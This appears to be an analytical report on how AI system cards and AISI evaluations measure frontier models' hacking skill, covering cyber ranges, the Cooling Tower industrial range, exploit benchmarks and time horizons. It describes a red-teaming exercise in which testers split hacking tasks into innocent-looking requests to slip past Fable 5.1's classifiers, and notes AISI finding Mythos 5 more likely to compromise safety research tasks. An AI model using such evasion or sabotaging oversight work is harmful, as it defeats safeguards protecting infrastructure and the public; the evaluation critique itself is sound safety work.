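| Domain | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser JavaScript engines | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Other open-source programs | Covered | Covered | Covered |
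| Linux kernel | Absent | Covered | Covered |
| Small corporate networks | Covered | Covered | Absent |
| Networks that respond to intruders | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Programs without source code | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result |
| Industrial systems (OT) | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Firmware | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The OT entries in the first two columns come from AISI's industrial range, which neither model completed. Both system cards include AISI's statement that "we draw no strong conclusion" about the model's ability to attack OT on its own. The Opus 5 card also includes AISI's usual caveats about missing defenders and the token budget, and two more: the ranges are small, and the model gets a starting point and an objective. These statements from an outside tester are the clearest description of limits in either cyber chapter.

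The cyber chapter for Mythos 5.1 has no range results. Anthropic reported four tests there, all on mainstream software, and gave no reason for leaving out CyScenarioBench or AISI's ranges. OT therefore went from partly covered to absent in the same card where Anthropic called the model its strongest yet at hacking. In the card's introduction, Anthropic says Fable's safeguards are meant to stop misuse such as using the model "to compromise critical public infrastructure", but none of the four capability tests involves infrastructure of that kind.

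No card reports a firmware task or notes the omission. The closest material is in the chapters on safeguards. The safeguards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers "more commonly an offensive technique". Firmware usually reaches outsiders in compiled form, so much firmware research is presumably blocked. The July and September cards report how often the safeguards block such requests. They give no separate figure for how well the model would perform without the block, which readers need to judge how much the blocking matters.

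Some indirect evidence suggests that the skill exists. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, notes that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in both closed-source and open-source software. This weakens the argument that a lack of source code would stop such a model, but it doesn't show how the model would handle unusual processors and hardware that a tester has to imitate.

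*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the newest version better at discovering vulnerabilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards, like their predecessors. The earlier cards had already measured vulnerability discovery on mainstream software. Readers interested in PLCs can learn little from the improvement without knowing what code the model searched.

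### Opus 5 finds flaws better than it exploits them

Anthropic wrote, "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks", and attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements. Opus 5 still did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on every test in its system card that compares the two, and it almost matched Mythos 5 on some measures.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
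|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full control, number of targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 98.0% or more |
| Firefox 147: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench: average flags out of 16, with prompts to keep going | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 12.61 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
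| CyScenarioBench: average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | Not reported |

The Opus 5 card gives Opus 4.8's crash rate on OSS-Fuzz as 38.5%, but the Mythos 5 card, published six weeks earlier, gives 61.5%. The two add up to 100%, so the 38.5% is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 failed. The table uses 61.5%, which makes Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 at finding crashes about 18 percentage points rather than 41.

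The contrast between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is sharpest on OSS-Fuzz. Opus 5 crashed nearly the same number of targets as Mythos 5, but took full control of only 4, while Mythos 5 took full control of 13. Judged by crash rates alone, the models would have appeared equal. Both worked on the same programs from the same starting points, and the two measures differed only in how far through the task they tracked progress.

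Anthropic also concludes from the Firefox results that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. But the Firefox test gives the model the crashes at the start, so it doesn't quite measure that skill. The test gives partial credit for gaining some control over the processor's registers, an early stage of exploitation. The evidence that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities comes only from OSS-Fuzz.

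In the Firefox trials, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 in turning partial progress into a working exploit. Of the 218 trials in which Opus 5 made at least partial progress, it produced a working exploit in 131 (60%), compared with 221 of 225 (98%) for Mythos 5 and about 13% for Opus 4.8. The three models differed much less in how often they made at least partial progress.

A small difference in reliability could produce a gap like this. If an exploit takes ten steps and each has to work, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of its attempts, while a model at 85% finishes about 20%. Anthropic does not explain the gap, and Opus 5 may instead lack some particular piece of exploit-writing knowledge. Either way, success at the first stage of a task poorly predicted success at the last, even on the same target. Firmware and PLCs add stages that these tests never required,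 such as making sense of unfamiliar hardware or of the physical process a PLC controls.

#### How far the Firefox score generalizes

In the Firefox test, the prompt gives the model one crash category as a starting point, but the model can survey the whole collection and choose whichever flaw looks most promising. It could succeed in all 250 trials by exploiting the same one or two flaws, so a 98% success rate doesn't show that it can exploit nearly any Firefox flaw.

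When Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile flyingpenguin blog post about the April system card, points to the figure showing this drop and quotes Anthropic's explanation that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs."

The post's objection holds against using the percentage as a measure of breadth, but the post goes too far in treating it as conclusive. Finding the two most useful flaws in a large collection and exploiting them reliably is a real skill. Anthropic's security researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts at the same engine, compared with 181 for Mythos Preview. The cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 report the same test without the breakdown, so readers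 can't tell whether the later models exploited more kinds of flaw or exploited the same two more reliably. OSS-Fuzz is more informative here because its scores come from many separate targets.

#### Different tests, different rankings

Neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 led on every network test. Mythos 5 scored 47.0% on CyScenarioBench and Opus 5 scored 33.7%, but in AISI's tests Opus 5 completed the corporate range in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 6. That gap could be chance, since two models that each succeed 70% of the time would differ by at least two successes in nearly half of such comparisons. AISI judged the two "similarly capable" at attacking small, weakly secured company networks. Neither model finished "Doing Life". Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On the industrial range, Opus 5 had the higher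 average.

Anthropic writes in its summary that Opus 5's cyber capabilities "fall short of Mythos 5". That describes the exploit tests well, but not cyber capability in general, because the order of the two models depends on the task. Since the ranking varies even across tested domains, there is little basis for applying either ranking to firmware.

#### Skill that nobody trained for

Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2 for Opus 4.8, without deliberate cyber training. If Anthropic is right about the cause, a model's skill in an area can rise sharply while its developer is working on something else. That would weaken the argument that a model is unlikely to be good at attacking PLCs because nobody trained it to.

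There is little evidence for that cause. Anthropic says only that the skill "likely" comes from general improvements, and the card reports no experiment that separates them from other explanations. Such an experiment might compare two versions of a model, one trained with security-related material and one without. Opus 5's training data included public web pages and text generated by other models, and either could contain a good deal of security work that nobody deliberately included. Ordinary programming practice also involves diagnosing crashes. A model "not deliberately trained" in the skill could therefore still have learned it from thousands of relevant examples.

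The card's results fit two explanations for the gains, which lead to different expectations for industrial systems. If the gains came from better reasoning and persistence, they should also help with a programmable logic controller (PLC). They should help less if they came from incidental practice with browsers and open-source code, because there is much less public material about proprietary controllers.

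### Conclusions that reach beyond the tests

Some of the cards' conclusions stay close to the evidence. AISI limited its judgment of Mythos 5, like its earlier judgment of Mythos Preview, to small, weakly secured networks that the model can already access. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 has "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have ever evaluated" fits the evidence less closely. It compares only models that Anthropic evaluated, but "overall" suggests that the tests covered hacking in general, when most of them concerned exploits for mainstream software.

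#### The two risk tiers

Anthropic bases its main conclusion about danger on two tiers. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but large operations still need people. In Tier 2, a model conducts operations "completely and autonomously", develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its foothold. Anthropic put both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, but wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 is "getting closer to Tier 2".

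The tier definitions don't mention a type of target, so placing a model in Tier 1 implies something about operations against power stations as well as browsers. The September tests are also a poor match for the boundary between the tiers, which concerns complete operations. Each of the four tests covers finding or exploiting a flaw in one program, so a model could get a perfect score on all four without moving from one computer to another. The ranges that Anthropic reported in June and July came closer to a complete operation, but the September card doesn't include them.

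The cyber chapters also don't give a score that would move a model into Tier 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, makes a similar complaint about the biology results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes the final judgment by feel, although he thinks most of its decisions are good. Judgment may be unavoidable when no test measures the threshold directly, but readers can't work out how a good or bad result on a PLC test would have changed the conclusion.

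#### A claim about every cyber task

The public Fable models use classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. When the classifiers flag a hacking request, an older Opus model usually answers it instead. They flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs with Fable 5 and consistently flagged requests across the cyber tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. It therefore published no cyber capability scores for Fable.

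This inference assumes that the classifiers recognize hacking as reliably in domains the tests left out as in those they included, which the card never states. A request to build a browser exploit is easy to identify, but a question about why an industrial controller rejects a command could come from an attacker or a maintenance engineer. If the classifiers miss an attacker's question, the full model answers it. Anthropic's listed categories for its automated attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards include ransomware, data theft and flaws in common server software, but not industrial equipment.

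In a September red-teaming exercise, testers at Trajectory Labs split hacking tasks into requests that looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. Four of the ten sessions that used this approach produced a working exploit, but in those four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. The exercise shows that the classifiers respond to how a request looks and can miss its purpose. It is not evidence of much added danger, because Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided.

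Anthropic drew the same conclusion about Fable 5.1 in the September card, but that conclusion is harder to defend for this model, even within the tested domains. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and its underlying model crashed 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably more useful than Opus 4.8 for finding vulnerabilities in source code, whether or not it gives more help with exploits.

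### What outsiders can check

*Simula's CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS is the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its researchers examined the cards but did not test the models. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or model settings that the public can't use.

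Anthropic's cyber suite is also hard for outsiders to check. OSS-Fuzz is an internal test. Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench challenges private so that models can't learn the answers in training, which is a good reason but still prevents checking. Outsiders can get ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but Anthropic ran its models with safeguards off, and most researchers have access only to the versions with safeguards on. Another weakness is that ExploitGym uses the same model that took the test to judge whether it captured a flag through the intended flaw. Anthropic discloses this but doesn't discuss whether a model might judge its own shortcuts too leniently.

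Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic's card as more informative than theirs on comparisons with competitors' models and on test questions that had leaked into training data. But it thought the card gave too little prominence to AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, placing it beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's analysis concerns whether readers can verify and fairly interpret what a card reports. Coverage is a separate matter, since even a perfectly reproducible score on V8 would measure performance only on V8.

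OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 also emphasized ordinary computing, relying mainly on CTFs and simulated computer networks for its cyber results. Anthropic's 2026 cards cover browsers and open-source code in much more depth, and two of them include an industrial range.

### What European and Californian rules require

Anthropic states in the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 system cards that its risk reporting is meant to satisfy the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

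The European code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. The code also requires evaluations to have external validity, so a company that tests a model only on browsers and office software should be able to explain why the results are a reasonable guide to its behavior elsewhere.

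Under the code, evaluators eliciting a model's capabilities should at least match the effort of the attackers in the risk scenario, for example through better tools, scaffolds, more computing time and further training. They should also guard against models that underperform on purpose. Anthropic's use of the standard scaffold for ExploitBench fits poorly with the call to match attackers' effort. Anthropic wrote of Opus 5 that it did not use "a custom scaffold designed to improve scores". A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, but a determined attacker would build a custom one. The prompts to keep going and the longer time limits make up for some of the difference.

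The code deals with limits mainly through the Model Report, a confidential document that companies send to the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, among other uncertainties. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic may therefore have told the AI Office more about industrial systems than it disclosed in its system cards. The code doesn't require companies to publish a list of the domains they left untested.

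SB 53 emphasizes publication more than test quality. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no standard for external validity or elicitation, so a developer that never tests firmware can comply by accurately summarizing what it did test.

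The law also defines catastrophic risk from hacking narrowly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The relevant category covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which resembles Anthropic's Tier 2. A model that helps a human attacker, step by step, to understand a water plant's controllers would generally fall outside that category, even if the attack succeeded.

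## Cooling Tower: a failed industrial test and what the failure showed

The industrial results in Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 came from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. Neither model completed it. Mythos Preview had also failed it, in April 2026, but a newer version of the same model completed it in May. The May result provides a check on what people concluded from the April failure.

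### The range and its first results

Cooling Tower has seven steps. AISI introduced it in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, together with The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network.

The researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses the data from The Last Ones and describes the setup there. A standard scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The data include five separate attempts per model, scored by nine milestones that group the 32 steps.

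Models improved steadily on the corporate range. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single attempt, which had a larger token budget, completed 22. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps on Cooling Tower reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and their best attempt completed three.

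Step counts are a rough measure of progress. The attempt that got furthest on the corporate range completed 22 of its 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. (AISI later raised its estimate for the range to 20 hours.) The steps of Cooling Tower may be just as uneven, so an average of 1.3 out of 7 doesn't mean a model was a fifth of the way to taking over the plant.

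The results at that point showed that no tested model had come close to completing this industrial range, and that the newest ones had started to make progress. They were weak evidence about OT skill. If the steps have to be done in order, a model that completes at most three never attempts the last three, so nobody had seen a model try to use the skills those steps require.

### The April failure

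Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps on the corporate range matched the best single attempt in the earlier tests, but the model could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI said this failure "does not necessarily show that the model is bad" at attacking operational technology (OT), because the model "got stuck on IT sections of this range."

AISI's explanation matters because a range labelled industrial can also contain many ordinary office computers. If these sit between the model's starting point and the industrial equipment, the model must get past them before it can show any OT skill.

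Suppose a range has an IT part followed by an OT part. Let *a* be the chance that a model gets through the IT part, and *b* the chance that it completes the OT part once it gets there. Then:

chance of completing the range = *a* × *b*

A model that never completes the range might have no OT skill (*b* = 0), or it might have excellent OT skill (*b* = 90%) but be unable to get through the IT part. The final score is the same in both cases. Only attempts that reach the OT part provide evidence about *b*, and there may be far fewer of those than the total. The table applies the first section's formula for repeated failures to ten invented attempts, none of which completes the OT part.

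| Attempts out of 10 that reached the OT part | 95% upper bound on *b* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the bottom row, the evaluator has run an industrial test ten times and learned nothing about the model's OT skill, so OT is still an untested domain. AISI didn't report how many steps Mythos Preview completed or how many of its attempts got past the IT sections, but the word "stuck" suggests that few or none of the attempts did.

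CTFs don't have this problem, because a model that fails one puzzle can still attempt the next. However, they don't test whether a model can link the steps together. A range tests this by making later steps depend on earlier ones, so when a model gets stuck early, the test doesn't show whether it could have completed the rest.

The April result therefore left OT skill unknown, but it showed that even within IT, success on one network doesn't guarantee success on another. The first model to take over AISI's entire corporate network faced ordinary computing problems in another range and couldn't solve them within 100 million tokens.

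The result can reasonably be counted as a failure at attacking industrial systems for a model working alone from the same starting point with the same budget. An attacker who starts on the office side has to get through the IT part first, and a model that can't do so will never reach the pumps, however well it understands them. This reasoning doesn't apply to an insider or an expert team that wants help only with the controllers. What matters for them is *b*, which the April test hadn't measured.

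### What Anthropic's shorter version left out

Anthropic reported a similar result in the Mythos Preview card, writing that the model "was unable to solve another cyber range simulating an operational technology environment." The card names neither the tester nor the range, so readers have to check elsewhere to confirm that it was Cooling Tower.

The industrial range in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card was almost certainly Cooling Tower. Anthropic and AISI both reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a corporate range but failed an industrial one, and AISI said in May that it had only two ranges. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that the ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, and that each has a defined end state. It printed nearly the same sentences in the Mythos 5 card in June, in a statement from AISI that named Cooling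 Tower. Anthropic estimated that the corporate range would take an expert "over 10 hours", which is compatible with AISI's estimate of 20.

Anthropic left out AISI's explanation that the model had got stuck on IT. Without it, a reader would naturally take the result as evidence of weakness at OT, when the only weakness AISI had identified was in IT. The next sentence of the card makes this reading more likely, because it pairs the result with a failure to find new ways out of a properly configured sandbox. That failure was in the skill being tested, whereas on Cooling Tower, by AISI's account, the model got stuck before it reached OT.

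Anthropic wrote that the size of the model's improvement over earlier models "is bounded by" its inability to complete the OT range within the token limit. This is defensible if it means only that the model couldn't do something in testing. It is unsupported as a claim about how much the model had improved at attacking OT, because an attempt that ends in the IT part sets no upper limit on OT skill. It also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's remark, a few lines earlier, that the results were a lower bound on performance.

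Anthropic did include several relevant cautions in the card. It mentioned the token limit, said that more tokens would probably help, and disclosed that the external tests used "an early snapshot" of the model. A careful reader could have inferred that the failure might not last, but could not have learned from the card that the obstacle was in IT.

Others left out more details when they summarized the card. *Section 3*, the online summary of its cyber chapter, lists the model as "unable to solve an operational technology cyber range." The summary says elsewhere that the results are a lower bound, but it doesn't mention the early snapshot or give a token limit alongside the failure. The line is true of that one test, but quoted alone it sounds like a general limit on the model.

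### A newer checkpoint completes the range

Developers often continue training a model after they give outside testers a checkpoint, or saved version, so two checkpoints with the same product name can perform differently. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

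A model has to get through both parts of the range to complete it, so a completed attempt is evidence about both. Since *a* can't be more than 1, *b* must be at least as large as the overall success rate. A model that completes the range 30% of the time therefore completes the OT part in at least 30% of the attempts that reach it, and perhaps far more often if most of its failures still happen in IT.

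Ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65%, the same as for the 3 in 10 on the corporate range in April. There would be only about a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more successes if the true rate were 7%, or three or fewer if it were 65%. If the newer checkpoint's true rate were 7%, it would fail all ten attempts about half the time, so AISI could easily have reported that it couldn't complete the range either.

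The May results showed that this checkpoint can sometimes get all the way through a small simulated industrial system, including its OT sections, but not that it can do so reliably or at another plant. Three months earlier, no model had got past the third step.

AISI didn't have to correct its April statement after this, because it had said only that the model didn't complete the range and that the reason might have nothing to do with OT. Anyone who had concluded from the shorter version that Mythos Preview was poor at OT now had to revise that view, even though the model still had the same name.

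Anthropic's April card reported the failure without naming the range, and AISI's May post reported the success on Cooling Tower without mentioning that it is an industrial range. Readers of the card might therefore not have noticed that both results came from the same range. They could make the connection in June, when AISI's statement in the Mythos 5 card described Cooling Tower as an industrial control system and mentioned Mythos Preview's three successes.

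#### How much the model changed

Neither AISI's post nor Anthropic's card gives the number of attempts on Cooling Tower in April. The ten attempts in AISI's April post were on the corporate range. Without the April number, the difference between zero successes in April and three in ten in May can't be attributed to a month's training.

The missing number makes a real difference. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good and the April one also had ten attempts. Three successes would then be scattered at random over twenty attempts, and the chance that all three belong to the newer checkpoint is:

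(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.105

Luck alone would therefore produce a split this lopsided about one time in ten. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts in April.

| Attempts in April, all failed | Chance that luck gives all three successes to the newer checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 3% |

The earlier checkpoint would have needed at least 16 failures to bring this figure below the customary 5%. The corporate range results are inconclusive because, if the checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least 6 successes to 3 about 18% of the time.

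The newer checkpoint may still have been better. AISI described its results as stronger, and AISI can see how far every attempt got, which is much more informative than a count of complete runs. But the published counts for Cooling Tower are not enough to tell how large the improvement was. If luck explained most of the difference, the case against the shorter version of the April result is even stronger, because the earlier checkpoint would already have been able to complete the range some of the time.

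The published results also don't show which skill improved. The earlier checkpoint may already have known enough about industrial systems and only needed further training to get past the IT obstacle, or the model may have improved at both. In the first case, the OT skill existed in April but the test couldn't detect it. AISI could probably tell which happened from its transcripts, but it hasn't published a step-by-step comparison.

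AISI concluded more generally from the new results that capability can jump without a new model release. A later version of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates." A statement that a named model failed a test is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the checkpoint. Even then, it may describe a version the company never offered to customers.

### Later models that did not finish

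Mythos Preview was still the only model that had completed Cooling Tower when Anthropic published AISI's results for Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 hadn't completed the range, and neither had Mythos 5, although AISI judged Mythos 5 similar to Mythos Preview on its cyber tests overall.

The result for Mythos 5 complicates the explanation that AISI gave in April. According to AISI, Mythos 5 "completed two operational technology milestones, but none of the other five." It is unclear from this wording whether the other five also involve operational technology (OT). If they all do, the model reached the industrial part and then made little progress, which is weak evidence of limited OT skill. If some are IT milestones, the model completed OT work without finishing the IT work, so the steps can't all depend on each other in a fixed order. A failure in IT would then hide less of the later work than the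 simple formula with *a* and *b* suggests.

Either way, AISI had now seen a model complete some OT work and fail to complete the rest. This was more evidence than the April result had provided, but AISI still drew no strong conclusion about OT.

Opus 5 is hard to place on the same scale. Its best attempts captured 3 of 5 flags, but AISI had reported steps for the earlier models and milestones for Mythos 5. A flag could cover one step or several, so 3 of 5 flags may not be twice as much progress as 2 of 7 milestones. The average number of steps completed is a more useful comparison, and Opus 5 averaged more than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

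AISI didn't say how many attempts either model made on Cooling Tower. If each made ten, chance alone would again produce a gap of zero successes to three about one time in ten. AISI had also tested early checkpoints of both models, as it had with Mythos Preview in April. The performance of the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is a reason not to treat either result as final.

### What the successes leave open

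The interval of 7% to 65% applies only to Cooling Tower, a single simulated plant, with the same checkpoint, scaffold and budget. AISI also made sure that a series of linked weaknesses would lead to the goal, and a real plant may have no such route.

The range also had no active defenders, so nobody acted on the suspicious activity it recorded. AISI wrote in May that its evidence didn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. AISI has since built a better-protected range, Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed it, but Zero Energy simulates a company's office and research network.

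The lack of defenders affects how to interpret the success rate. A model with a 30% chance per attempt has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only if every attempt starts from a clean copy of the system, as it does on a range. The seven attempts that failed in May therefore didn't make any other attempt harder. At a working plant, the first failure may alert an engineer, and staff would then be looking for an intruder during the second attempt.

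The test also involved no real equipment. A system can accept a command without any lasting physical effect, and a simulation captures this only as far as its builders understood the process and programmed it in. Completing the range shows that the model reached the end state AISI had defined. Whether the same actions would have disrupted a real cooling system depends on details of the machinery that a seven-step simulation may leave out. Later in the year, researchers at the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents on physical industrial equipment, which Townsend (2026) reported in October in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

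## AISI's cyber time horizons: how testing effort changes the score

AISI's May 2026 post reporting the first completed run of Cooling Tower was mainly about time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate drops below a chosen level, in this case 80%. AISI published more estimates in July, and they vary greatly with how much text a model may read and write. One model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a small text budget and about four hours with a large one. This is an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation.

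### From task results to a horizon

AISI estimates time horizons from its "narrow" cyber tasks, self-contained exercises that each test a particular skill. The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The tasks range from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience.

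AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the success rate to the human time. The curve is a logistic one, which is S-shaped and in its usual form can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task. The evaluator picks the *h* and *k* that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The value of *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

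With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expects it to solve 80% of the tasks that an expert would need that long to finish, provided that they resemble the ones in the narrow suite.

The cyber skills AISI names are vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does, so it overlaps with firmware research, but AISI mentions no industrial protocols or controllers. We therefore can't infer from the 16-minute figure whether a model could do a 16-minute job on a PLC. AISI also warns that, even within its suite, models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. METR, a research nonprofit that estimates time horizons for software work, says in *Task-Completion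 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that AI agents did worse on messier ones.

Horizons are most useful for tracking change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

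### Six long tasks and no failures

Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

If a model passes every task in a test, the test sets no upper limit on its ability, because only failures can show where that ability ends. In the formula, a success on a 12-hour task fits an *h* of one day, but it fits one month better and one year better still. AISI's statistical penalty on extreme values can keep the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. AISI wrote that without the cap, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". The cap keeps results comparable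 over time and makes models fail often enough for AISI to measure them. However, the published horizon then describes a model held back by the cap.

Six successes don't establish a very high minimum success rate either. Suppose a model can solve a share *q* of all tasks of this length and the six are a random sample. The chance that it solves all six is *q*^6, which is 5% when *q* is about 61%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore consistent with a model that fails nearly four in ten such tasks. To show 80% reliability at that level, AISI would need the model to solve 14 different tasks without a failure, and to show 99% it would need 299. METR gives the number of tasks required as one reason for not reporting a 99% horizon.

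Other evaluators have run out of hard tasks too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its expanded suite as "nearly saturated". *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the security company Irregular, reports the same of many benchmarks for specific cyber tasks. Saturation also affects inferences about untested domains, because it leaves a developer with no failures to cite as evidence that harder tasks are out of reach.

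### How the token limit lowers the estimate

AISI acknowledged in May that the 2.5-million-token cap and its simple scaffold both understate what models can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which reported AISI's earlier range experiments, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress but took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

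In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured time horizons with larger token budgets. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated 80% horizon for frontier models from roughly two hours to 14 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would have taken about 13 months to achieve the same sevenfold increase.

A fixed token cap reduces the horizon so much because it affects the longest tasks most. AISI compared human completion time with the fewest tokens any model had needed, across 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the two rose nearly in proportion. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore ample for a ten-minute task but may stop a ten-hour task long before the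 model could finish. No model completed AISI's 20-hour corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The cap also lowered the estimated speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which corresponds to a doubling time nearly 40% shorter. Despite the average gains, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

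#### When extra tokens do not help

An international testing exercise found almost no benefit from larger token budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports how the UK, Singapore and seven other members of a network of public AI testing bodies ran two unnamed models on two CTF collections. Both models stopped improving before one million tokens. One of them used its whole budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder collection, but doubling the limit to five million tokens made hardly any difference. The model ran out of tokens because it spent them on unproductive approaches, so the exhausted budgets weren't evidence that the limit had caused the failures.

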